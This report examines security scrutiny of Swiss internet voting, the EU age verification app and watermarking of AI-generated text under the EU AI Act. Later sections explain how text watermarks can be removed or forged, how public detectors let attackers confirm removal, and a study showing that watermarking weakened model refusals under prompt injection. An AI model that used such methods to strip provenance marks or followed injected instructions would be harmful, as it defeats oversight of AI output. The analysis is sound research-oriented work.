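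The first flaw became public on March 12, 33 days after the release. It undermined universal verifiability, because someone running part of the system could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed the auditors' check. In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the Federal Chancellery accepted that the system therefore did not meet the legal requirements. It also told Swiss Post to reconsider its conditions for access to the code.

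### Replies, a further flaw and the government's review

Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* argued that an attacker would have needed control of the company's secured computers and help from several insiders. This defence was weak because universal verifiability exists partly to catch dishonest insiders. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

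Scytl called the attacks "highly unlikely – not to say impossible – to perform", according to iTnews' *E-voting vendor Scytl criticises researchers that found vulnerability*, but changed the code. It added that people should not use the findings to stir up controversy about online voting. Lewis replied that Scytl had a conflict of interest in judging how serious the risk was. The Australian state of New South Wales, then holding an election with Scytl software, found the same defect in its system.

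Later in March, Swiss Post and a team of researchers reported a flaw in individual verifiability that also affected the system four cantons were already using. Swiss Post said it could rule out past manipulation because exploiting the flaw would have produced invalid votes, which officials would have noticed on decryption. The Federal Chancellery (2019) had no indication that anyone had altered votes. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the May 19 vote and gave up the existing version that summer.

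PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts* reported that Lewis's team had passed up any reward from the bounty programme. Lewis says Swiss Post later awarded them 5,000 francs, a tenth of the top prize for the intrusion test.

The Chancellery commissioned three outside reviews of the older system, including one by Teague and Pereira. It later concluded that the certification rules had not worked, because the certifiers had missed significant flaws that outsiders found once they could read the code. Haines and colleagues credit the Swiss disclosure law with these discoveries and doubt that systems in countries without such a law are any safer. Their evidence for other countries is limited, but the New South Wales case supports them, because researchers found the defect in that state's system by reading Swiss code.

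In June 2019 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, shelved its plan to make online voting a regular third way to vote. The canton of Geneva withdrew its rival system around the same time, which left Switzerland with no online voting for about four years.

### The 2022 ordinance

According to the Canton of Basel-Stadt, Swiss Post bought the source code from Scytl in 2020 and continued developing the system in-house. Meanwhile, the federal government and the cantons consulted academics and rewrote the rules. The new Ordinance on Electronic Voting took effect on July 1, 2022.

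The Federal Chancellery's ordinance (2022) requires cantons to ensure that the source code and its documentation are public, along with instructions that let experts compile and run the system on their own machines. Cantons must also publish evidence that the working programs came from the published code. Without that evidence, outsiders might spend months studying software that isn't used for voting.

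The Federal Chancellery now commissions most of the examiners itself, whereas cantons or the system's operator used to arrange certification. This addresses Anderson's point that evaluators paid by the vendor tend to miss flaws. The Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists four areas of work: the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and operations at Swiss Post and in the cantons, and an intrusion test. Cantons must also offer a permanent bug bounty, which Swiss Post runs for them.

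The ordinance on political rights, revised at the same time, limits online voting to 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the national electorate. Voters abroad don't count towards the limits, and neither do people with disabilities who cannot otherwise vote in secret without help. When the government set the limits, they were far above the highest share of resident voters ever allowed to vote online, which was just under 2.5%, in February 2019. They still restrict how many votes a failure could affect while the trials continue. Every system must now offer both kinds of verifiability, however few people use it.

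The Chancellery estimated that the first stage of the redesign would cost the cantons 1.2 to 1.5 million francs and the federal government about 1.25 million.

### Bounties and public tests since 2021

Swiss Post offers a bounty of up to €230,000 to anyone who can alter votes without voters or auditors detecting it. Its published rules include a legal safe harbour, under which Swiss Post treats tests that follow the rules as authorised access under Swiss criminal law. If a third party takes legal action against a tester who followed the rules, Swiss Post will tell the authorities that the tester complied. It publishes every finding it accepts.

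By March 2026 the programme had received 396 reports. The average reward paid was €2,087 and the highest was €40,000. *Ensuring greater security* (Dauner, 2026) puts total payments at about €246,000 by early July, barely more than the maximum offered for a single flaw. At the average reward, that total equals roughly 120 payments.

The table shows how the reports have changed, based on Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) and its updates for March 2022, December 2022 and September 2025.

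| Period | Reports | Paid | Paid per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2021 | 18 | at least €27,250 | about €1,500 |
| January to March 2022 | 14 | €17,450 | about €1,250 |
| October to December 2022 | 7 | €6,400 | about €910 |
| July to September 2025 | 103 | €4,500 | about €44 |

In the last of these periods, Swiss Post rejected 84 reports, confirmed five minor ones and was still reviewing 14. This may be because testers had already found the easier flaws, as Anderson's model predicts. But the number of poor reports also rose sharply, a problem the PHP team also had.

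Swiss Post has also held a public intrusion test each year since 2022. The 2022 test produced two reports and the 2024 test four, and the company confirmed one minor finding each time. The 2026 test ran from July 6 to 24. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports that it drew 85 submissions, that Swiss Post confirmed six of them, and that rewards totaled about 38,000 francs. Swiss Post rated one finding high, one medium and four low. The most serious could have affected the availability of the voting server, but not the security of votes already cast.

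Swiss Post attaches some importance to turnout, which rose from 2,600 internet addresses in the 2025 test to 5,479 in 2026. But Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post’s e-voting system* reports 6,923 for 2024, when testers found almost nothing. Addresses are also a poor measure of effort, because one person can use several and many visitors only look around. A rule change may matter more, because in 2026 Swiss Post switched off some outer network defences for 20 selected testers, who could then examine the system in greater depth. It has not said how many of the six findings came from them.

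### Bounty hunters and commissioned examiners

Bounty hunters have mostly found faults in the code and the web service. They have sometimes reported on the cryptography too, and Swiss Post paid €7,750 for two such reports in late 2021. But none of the 103 reports in the third quarter of 2025 concerned the cryptographic protocol. Checking a protocol can take a specialist months, and bounty hunters, unlike commissioned examiners, are paid only if they find something.

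Examiners can report that a document is incomplete, whereas a bounty hunter has to show that a flaw would have some effect. According to the Federal Chancellery's *E-voting*, the first commissioned examination, published in April 2022, found that the documents left out some matters critical to security, so it was unclear how parts of the system were supposed to work. Such gaps can hide flaws. After academic reviewers noticed that the documents did not fully explain how parts of the system authenticated each other's data, Swiss Post investigated and found a possible attack on individual verifiability. It blocked the attack before cantons resumed internet voting in 2023.

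The comparison somewhat favours the examiners, because they saw early drafts when there was more to find. Academics working on their own initiative, who belonged to neither group, made the most important discoveries of 2019. Bounties and commissions are therefore best seen as additions to free access, which lets anyone with the right expertise examine whatever seems suspicious.

By May 2026 the Federal Chancellery had published ten batches of examination reports. The January batch covered a new software release and included a check on operations in four cantons, among them Basel-Stadt. In 2024 the Chancellery's examiners had assessed the cantons against every relevant criterion, but this time they chose 27 requirements that the new software might affect. This sensibly saved effort, but an audit built around software changes can easily miss problems unrelated to software.

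### The votes Basel-Stadt could not decrypt

On March 5, 2026, three days before a national referendum, Basel-Stadt warned that it might be unable to open its electronic ballot box. The canton never opened it, and Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that 2,048 votes went uncounted and that about 10,300 of the canton's citizens abroad could vote online.

The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), a review written jointly by five other cantons, explains that officials preparing a vote create two random passwords, one for the canton's administrators and one for its electoral board. Decryption requires both, so neither group can read the votes alone. Passwords of 19 characters would have been strong enough, but the cantons chose 50 so that nobody could memorise both.

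Officials store each password on three USB keys, each protected by a PIN. After ten wrong PINs, a key permanently erases its contents. In Basel-Stadt, officials could not open any of the three keys holding the administrators' password. Swiss Post's system was working and the encrypted votes were intact, but nobody could decrypt them. Verifiability can reveal that someone has altered votes, but it cannot recover a lost password.

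Three independent failures are very unlikely. If each key had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million times. A shared cause is far more plausible, but it could be a faulty batch, a mistake in setting up the keys or deliberate interference. In Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), the security researcher ranked first in Swiss Post's bounty programme suggests that someone with physical access entered wrong PINs on purpose. This is speculation, but prosecutors opened a criminal case and said they had found indications of possible electoral fraud, according to Swissinfo. The canton also commissioned an external inquiry, which had not reported when the other cantons finished their review in June.

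An attack test would probably not have found this problem. The bounty rules offer €30,000 to €40,000 for making a stored vote impossible to decrypt, as happened in Basel-Stadt, but they exclude physical attacks on devices and attempts to deceive staff. Those exclusions are reasonable, because a bounty should not encourage people to break into town halls, but they leave officials to test their own safes, backups and checklists.

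The five cantons concluded that their procedures were sound when people followed them, but still made changes. They now keep an extra copy of the administrators' password on an encrypted offline computer, so that the password no longer depends on one kind of device. They also rewrote the checklist so that officials confirm, before voting starts, that every backup works and opens with its PIN. They are still considering whether to keep a copy at another site, which would make loss less likely but give thieves another copy to steal.

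### Opponents of online voting

Some opponents reject online voting however well it is tested. Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* mentions a cross-party campaign in 2019 to stop it altogether. PortSwigger's headline quotes a critic who dismissed "foolish publicity stunts". That criticism was partly fair to the 2019 intrusion test, which found nothing serious in a system with three critical flaws.

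The stronger objections concern problems that testing cannot resolve. A voter's computer can reveal their vote even if it cannot change it unnoticed, and the bounty excludes attacks that break the system's trust assumptions, such as infiltrating the printing office. Few citizens could check the mathematical proofs themselves, while almost anyone can watch a paper count. Many academic cryptographers still regard secure internet voting for government elections as an unsolved problem.

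Reversemode replies that paper elections also rely on computers to collect and transmit results. They do, but officials can recount the paper if those computers fail, and Basel-Stadt had nothing to recount. Lewis supports online voting if the systems stand up to the highest standards of scrutiny. Paper voting also has drawbacks for voters abroad, who depend on international post, and for people who cannot fill in a ballot alone, so limited trials for these groups are easier to defend than online voting for everyone.

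The political scientist Lucas Leemann, quoted by Reversemode, called the Basel failure "a significant setback" that gives opponents a concrete example. So far it has led only Basel-Stadt to suspend its trial, until the end of 2026. Graubünden, St. Gallen and Thurgau chose to continue, and the Federal Council granted Lucerne a licence to resume trials in the summer. Neuchâtel also plans to resume.

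## The European Union's age verification app

Swiss law requires the authorities to publish an internet voting system's code and invite outsiders to attack it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also published the code of its age verification app. But the Commission's president declared the app ready before outsiders had given it much hostile scrutiny, and the first serious flaws became public the next day.

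### What the app should prove

The app should let people prove to a website that they are over 18, or another set age, without revealing who they are. It is a template that member states and private companies can turn into their own apps or build into existing identity apps, as the European Commission explains in *EU Age Verification Solution*. Scytáles of Sweden and T-Systems of Germany developed it under a contract that the Commission put out to tender in 2024 with a budget of €4 million.

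An age check takes three steps:

1. The user proves their age once to an approved issuer, for example with a passport, through a banking app or in person at a post office.
2. The issuer sends the phone a signed proof of age. The app is supposed to save only the fact that the user is over the limit, without a name or date of birth.
3. When a website asks, the app answers yes or no, and the website checks that the answer comes from an approved issuer.

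If the phone showed every website the same signed proof, the websites could compare records and track the user across sites. The European Commission therefore has issuers supply proofs in batches, and each proof works only once. But an issuer could still identify a visitor if it secretly kept a list of the proofs it made and matched it against a website's records. The Commission says that nobody retains this information, but users have to trust that this is true.

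A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the issuer and the website not to match their records. The phone proves that it holds a validly signed credential without showing the credential, and each proof is different, so the issuer and the website have nothing to match. The servers that shuffle votes in Switzerland use a related technique to show that the shuffle was done correctly.

In April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android but not on iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* (2026). iPhone users would get batches of single-use proofs in the meantime. The project's documentation site, ageverification.dev, now lists zero-knowledge proofs for iPhones too.

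### What platforms have to do

No EU law requires a platform to use the app. The Digital Services Act requires platforms that children can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect them, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaches. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on this duty, which call for age verification on pornography and gambling sites and reject the usual box that visitors tick to say they are adults.

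The law firm King & Spalding, in *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026), calls the app a benchmark rather than a mandate. A platform may use another method if it shows that the method is as accurate and as private, which the firm argues effectively reverses the burden of proof. The firm advises companies that would have to meet that burden, but events support its reading. In late April the Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook, and the law firm Matheson notes that the announcement pointed to the app as a reference.

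The pressure may soon grow because the Commission proposed a Kids Act on September 17, 2026. The Act would ban children under 13 from social media and require parental supervision until 15. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports that enforcement would rely on the app. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) adds that the checks would extend to app stores, games and AI services. Member states and the European Parliament still have to approve the proposal.

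### April 2026

On April 15 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the app was "technically ready and soon available for citizens to use" (*Statement by President von der Leyen with Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). She said it was "completely anonymous" and "fully open source – everyone can check the code", and that platforms had "no more excuses". A Commission news item published the same day, *European age verification app to keep children safe online* (2026), called the app "ready for deployment". Neither text mentioned an independent audit or a bug bounty.

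The security consultant Paul Moore checked the code and said on X on April 16 that he had hacked the app in less than two minutes, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission still needs to tinker with age verification app* (2026). He reported that the app did not properly protect sensitive data on the phone or the locks meant to keep other people out. The French hacker Baptiste Robert confirmed his findings, as heise online's *EU age verification app* reports.

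The Commission first replied that the hackers had tested an outdated demonstration version, which the hackers denied. It later said that the "final version" online was also a demonstration, and that the finished product for citizens was still to come. On April 17 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission was updating the app. He said it had published the code so that developers could "play with it" and help improve it (RTÉ's *EU updates age-check app after vulnerabilities found*). Biometric Update's *New version of EU age verification app to follow biometrics bypass* quotes him as saying he could not rule out more updates.

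TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem* reports that on April 23 Moore acknowledged that the update encrypted data the old version had left readable, but said he could still get past the app's protections. This second reported bypass has less support than the first, because the press reports rely on Moore's word alone.

### The proof and the phone

Moore found flaws in the app, but nobody reported a way to forge the cryptographic proof. A person who got past the phone's locks could use someone else's genuine proof but could not create a new one. A different app built to the same specification might not have these flaws. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, said the flaws were in test versions and not in any live system (Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app, but member states are wary*). The association had little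 reason to defend the app, because its members sell competing age checks, although they would also suffer if the public lost faith in age checks generally.

The distinction is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because the cryptography proves only that a phone holds a credential issued to an adult. Only the locks connect that credential to the person holding the phone, and if they fail, the website receives a valid proof about the wrong person. Similarly, Clipper's enforcement feature failed while its cipher lasted. Member states will also build on the same code, so a flaw they leave in place could appear in several national apps.

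Even perfect locks would not stop an adult from unlocking the app and handing over the phone. The cryptographer Olivier Blazy gives the example of his nephew borrowing his phone. This is hard to detect because the privacy features prevent anyone from linking two proofs, even when one adult has vouched for 30 children. An issuer that counted each use could catch the adult, but it would also record everyone else's habits. The designers chose privacy over stricter enforcement, which seems right for a tool that 450 million people may have to use.

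Anja Lehmann, a cryptographer at Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, criticized the cryptographic design itself. She told heise online that the app relied on pseudonyms, which website operators could use to link a person's activity over long periods. Single-use proofs should prevent most of this linking if every app uses each proof only once. In April, however, the iPhone version still lacked zero-knowledge proofs, so the claim that "users cannot be tracked" described the intended design better than the code people could inspect.

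### Open code and the word "ready"

Because the code was open, outsiders found the flaws within a day, before the public could download the app. Moore predicted that the product would be "the catalyst for a massive data leak", but hardly anyone had given it real data yet. If the code had been closed, a member state might have released an app with the same flaws and learned of them only after a criminal exploited them.

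The scrutiny came too late. The Commission had published a blueprint in July 2025 and a second version that October, which it said member states, platforms and users were "thoroughly" pilot testing. Either the pilots missed the flaws or nobody acted on them. Pilot tests mainly establish whether a product works for people who want it to work. Publishing the design evidently hadn't attracted enough hostile readers either, but von der Leyen's announcement did so within hours. Red-teaming the app over the winter would probably have exposed the same flaws without the headlines.

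The computer scientist René Mayrhofer, who posts as rene_mobile (2026), wrote on April 17 that researchers' quick checks of the code could not replace a systematic review. He called the code a "fairly expensive" prototype that needed a stable set of features, tests with different issuers and detailed independent audits. On April 29 the European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) recommended "independent third-party scrutiny" but asked member states to arrange it. Each national version needs its own test because the versions will differ, but that does not justify delaying a test of the shared template.

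Part of the dispute was about what "ready" meant. In *The EU approach to age verification*, the European Commission now says that the template became "feature ready" on April 15 and that others can customise it. This claim is narrower than von der Leyen's and easier to defend, because software can have all its planned features and still be insecure.

The project's own documentation is more open about the app's limits. The readme for ageverification.dev's *Age Verification (AV) Android application* describes the app as a reference implementation "under active development". It warns that the code "does not cover everything needed for a production deployment" and leaves tasks such as secure storage, key management and user authentication to whoever adapts it. ageverification.dev's *Production Hardening* adds that the template uses a mock issuer and server, which a real deployment has to replace.

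Governments could therefore start building in April, so in that sense the app was "technically ready". But von der Leyen was addressing the public and warning platforms, and neither could use an app that no citizen could install. If she had said that the template was complete and that researchers had three months to attack it, Moore's findings would have looked like an expected result of that testing. A government that announces a safeguard as ready should say which version it means, who has tried to break it and what remains to be done. Otherwise, critics will test the claim in its strongest sense, as Moore did.

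### The Swiss identity wallet

Switzerland took a slower route with swiyu, the app that will hold its national electronic identity. In July 2025, the government started a bug bounty open only to hackers it invited. eid.admin.ch's *swiyu bug bounty programme now open to the public* (2026) reports that these hackers found 12 vulnerabilities: one of high severity, six medium and five low. On April 15, 2026, the day of von der Leyen's announcement, the government opened the bounty to everyone. It publishes the results every quarter.

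Opening in stages let the developers learn about the worst flaws while few people were looking, and the public stage still came before launch. The 12 findings show that the Swiss government expected flaws and paid people to find them before it asked citizens to trust the wallet. They don't prove that swiyu is safer than the EU's app, since the count also depends on how many people searched and how hard. The government was also able to wait, though delay is a real drawback if people need the service. In mid-2026, Biometric Update reported that the launch faced another delay.

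### Whom the app has to stop

The Commission accepts that people can get around the app, for instance by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. It compares the app to age checks on alcohol, which are useful even though some teenagers still get alcohol. Asked about circumvention, a spokesperson told TechRadar that the aim was "avoiding the unintended exposure of kids to inappropriate content". Moore objects in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* that this is the wrong threat model because "the threat actor is the user", who never wanted the check and will look for ways around it.

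The Commission's answer is reasonable for pornography, because even an imperfect barrier will stop many accidents, such as a nine-year-old following a bad link. It works much less well for the Kids Act, because hardly any child opens a social media account by accident. Under a ban, the app would have to keep out millions of children who want to get in, often with friends or older siblings willing to help. The Commission is now proposing to use the app for social media, but the defence it has published addresses pornography.

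Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, told TechRadar that developers can fix the app's flaws, but that governments would still be introducing a technology that won't do its job. He also worries that the checks could shut out refugees and others without documents. More than 400 scientists, including Preneel, had already called for a halt to age checks.

The weaknesses of the alternatives strengthen the case for a common tool. Australia banned social media for under-16s but left the method of checking age to the platforms. Reuters describes a trial in which testers opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and the platforms asked for proof of age on none of them. If platforms had been asking one in 17 such users for proof, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing no requests across 50 accounts. Commercial checks also put users' data at risk. TechRadar mentions a breach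 at a company working for the chat service Discord that exposed the records of more than 70,000 users. To get that many records from the EU's app, an attacker would have to break into users' phones one at a time.

### The rollout

The Commission hoped to make the app available across the EU by the end of 2026, starting with Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain. It now looks very likely to miss that target. Cyprus has promised to build age checks into its national wallet by early 2027, after the deadline, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Δέσμευση Κύπρου για ενσωμάτωση μηχανισμού επαλήθευσης ηλικίας στο ψηφιακό πορτοφόλι*. In July, The Irish Times' *Proving age and complying with roadside garda checks among potential uses* (2026) still listed proof of age as only a possible use of Ireland's state app.

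Some governments would rather not use the template. Biometric Update, citing Politico, reported in the spring that Ireland, France and Poland preferred software developed at home and that Germany had no plans to release the app. Estonia called the April flaws a big red flag, so the early announcement may have lost the Commission at least one willing partner.

Many governments also see little point in a temporary app when EU law already requires them to offer, by December 6, 2026, a full digital identity wallet that can also prove age. The wallets are late too, and in September Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline.

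## Marks on AI-generated content under the EU AI Act

EU law sets a goal for marking AI-generated content and leaves the design to companies, whereas the European Commission paid for its age verification app and published the code. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce so that software can recognise the output as artificial. The methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026).

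The last few words give companies a lot of leeway, because a mark's failure is excused if nobody knows how to make a better one. But the Act contains no threat model, so it is hard to say in advance which failures would be excused.

The duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Companies learned the practical details late, because the code of practice that explains how to comply came out on June 10.

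### The code of practice

Six independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes itself as voluntary. The Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply, while others have to persuade national authorities, case by case, that another method is good enough.

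About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. On November 18, the European Commission counted 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list.

*EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, summarises the providers' section. If no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements, a provider must use at least two layers of marking, which in practice means signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark in the content. Free-form text needs only a watermark, because metadata does not survive copying and pasting. Text of under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark.

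Providers must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free access without volume limits.

Each provider has its own key, so someone who finds a suspicious post may have to check it with many detectors. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) gives the example of 100 companies offering the same open model, which would require checking the post with 100 detectors. The code therefore requires providers to make their watermark detectors interoperable by February 2, 2027. They can use a standard interface that passes queries to the right detector, a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector, a shared detector, or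 an equally good alternative.

The rules on testing are much less detailed. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Article 50 does not require companies to evaluate their marks under a shared protocol or let an independent body audit them. They say the code does not add either requirement. The Swiss rules for internet voting are much stricter about testing.

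### Signed metadata

Most companies use an open metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When an AI system makes a picture, the provider's software records where the picture came from, computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

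Signed metadata uses ordinary cryptography and follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The method is public and everyone can have a detector, but having one doesn't help anybody forge a signature, so a valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from. A missing signature tells the reader almost nothing, because metadata is easily lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes.

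A watermark is added as a second layer because it can remain in the picture after the metadata is gone. But Nemecek and colleagues warn that the two layers can contradict each other after someone edits the file, and nobody has settled which to believe.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one partly at random. A watermark influences which token the model picks.

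In the "green list" method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at every step. The software slightly raises the scores of the green ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number.

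In a 200-token passage with γ at 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 passages.

The score grows with the square root of the length, so the same share of green tokens is much stronger evidence in a long text:

| Tokens | Green tokens (65%) | z | Chance of so high a score in unmarked text |
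|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion |

Human-written text dilutes the watermark. If a person wrote half of the 200 tokens, and only the usual 50% of those are green, the expected number of green tokens drops to 115 and z drops to 2.1. Raising z back to 4.2 would take 800 tokens of the same mixture.

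The green list method makes some words more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, uses the key to give each one a value, and selects one through a knockout tournament in which the higher value wins each match.

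A simplified tournament with one round shows where the signal comes from. Suppose the software draws two candidate words, each with a value of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the higher value wins. If the candidates are different words, the winner has the value 1 three times in four. If the same word is drawn twice, its value is 1 only half the time. When two words are equally likely, the winner's average value is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. When the model is 99% sure of one word, the average is only 0.505. A detector would need about 256 tokens to reach a z of 4 in the equally likely case, but about 160,000 in the 99% case. Real systems run more rounds and need less text, but predictable passages still carry a much weaker mark.

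Computer code is full of such passages. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. The detector caught only 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On code, it did barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the mark.

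These results make the code of practice's 200-token threshold look optimistic, since the passages were unedited. A better detector would catch more passages. The researchers used a simple average, but Google also supplies a trained detector. Companies may also use a stronger mark.

### What Anthropic and Google say about their marks

Google has marked text in its Gemini products with SynthID since 2024. It reported that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a live comparison of nearly 20 million responses. Google DeepMind (2024) said SynthID did not reduce quality but "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content.

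Anthropic uses a version of the same method. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the mark adds no hidden characters, has no practical effect on quality and cannot identify a user. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. The mark is sparser in code and may not be detectable in text Claude has only proofread. Light editing probably won't remove it completely, but a full rewrite will. Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models, though for six of them it may be unreliable when developers change certain settings.

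Claude users protested after the announcement in August 2026, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Many feared the mark would make generated code worse. Experiments by Nemecek and colleagues suggest this fear was mostly unfounded. The mark changed prose no more than an ordinary rerun did. One model's programs passed their tests as often as before, while the other's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

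But the experiments tested the published method, and outsiders cannot test Anthropic's or Google's actual settings. They can look for hidden characters, and those checks have supported Anthropic's account. The promise about privacy is harder to verify, because a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by seeing which key matched it, and nobody outside would notice. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but Nemecek and colleagues want independent auditors to examine how companies manage their keys. They also ask companies to publish their settings and matched samples of marked and unmarked text. These requests seem reasonable for a mandated safeguard, and the samples would cost very little to produce.

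The law seems to have changed OpenAI's policy on marking text. The company had built a text watermark by 2024 but withheld it, partly because it thought the mark was too easy to remove and worried that it would flag text wrongly. In October 2026 it said it would mark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

### Removal and forgery

*No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) reported that common design choices left text marks surprisingly easy to remove. Robin Staab of ETH Zürich, whose team had developed other attacks, said that the best marks fell short of what regulators required (*It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, MIT Technology Review, 2024). According to a literature survey by Nemecek and colleagues, marks usually survive light edits and mixing with human writing if enough marked text remains,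 but paraphrasing weakens them substantially and translation destroys them.

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved more generally in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that an attacker who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites of it can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Roughly, if a detector rarely flags text that was never watermarked, it must treat most good versions of a text as unmarked. An attacker who can freely rewrite the text without lowering its quality will therefore end up with an unmarked version.

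The theorem rules out a text mark that stops every capable opponent. Marks can still be useful, because removing them may be difficult and most people may not bother. The Act's requirement therefore depends heavily on the phrase "as far as this is technically feasible", and arguments about compliance will have to be about how hard a mark is to remove.

Forgery is a separate danger. If someone could put a company's mark on text that its model did not generate, they could discredit a genuine document or get its author into trouble.

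### The trouble with a public detector

A text watermark can partly follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Google published its method, and the security depends on the key. But the code of practice also calls for people to be able to check for the mark, and a detector open to everyone lets anyone trying to remove or forge a mark find out whether they have succeeded. Testers in the music industry's challenge got the same kind of feedback from its server.

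A company can limit the number of queries to its detector, or have it return a yes or no instead of a score. Both measures also hamper honest researchers. Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to report scores, because outsiders can't measure error rates properly from yes-or-no answers. As a compromise, they suggest showing scores only to accredited parties.

*PURA* (2026), which proposes a robust watermark, raises a related worry that publishing strong designs may encourage stronger attacks. The same is true of ciphers, yet the open competitions still produced good ones. But a cipher can remain secure against an opponent who studies it for decades, while Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to text marks whether or not their designs are secret.

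*Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* describes a text watermark that anyone can detect with a public key but nobody can forge without the private key. A company could release the detector without enabling forgery, but people could still use it to check whether they had removed a mark. For images, the paper shows that a mark could in theory be both publicly detectable and robust, but that current machine learning is not good enough to build one.

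Companies can repair a text mark fairly easily by changing the key or the method for new text. But text already in circulation keeps its old mark, so companies also have to keep and protect the old keys.

### False accusations

Watermark detectors are more precise than software that uses writing style to estimate whether text is AI-generated. Research has found that style-based detectors flag non-native English writers too often, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. Those findings do not directly apply to watermark detectors, which look for one company's key and ignore style.

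The mark can still mislead people about who wrote something. Anthropic says its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A student who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will hand in a fully marked essay, because Claude chose every English word. The ideas are the student's, but a university with a strict rule might treat the mark as proof of cheating. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that public relations staff who use Claude to clean up or translate a press release could have the same problem.

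Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complains that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label. The newspaper example confuses the duty to label with the duty to watermark. An article can go without a visible label if a human reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but the company that made the model must still put a hidden mark in the text. Anthropic replied the next day that proofread text would contain so few of Claude's words that there might be nothing to detect.

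Companies have not published how they set their detectors' thresholds. As with image filters, even a low error rate produces many false flags when detectors check large volumes of text. A person who disputes a flag also has to rely on a detector run by the company whose model supposedly wrote the text. *PURA* warns against punishing anyone based on a detection alone. Schools and employers could adopt this sound advice without waiting for better detectors.

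### Side effects on model guardrails

A mark changes which words a model picks, so it can also change whether the model refuses a harmful request. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026, tested SynthID-Text on six models and found that the mark altered how accurately they used software tools. The mark also weakened refusals under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. On some models, marking had a larger effect on behaviour than changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

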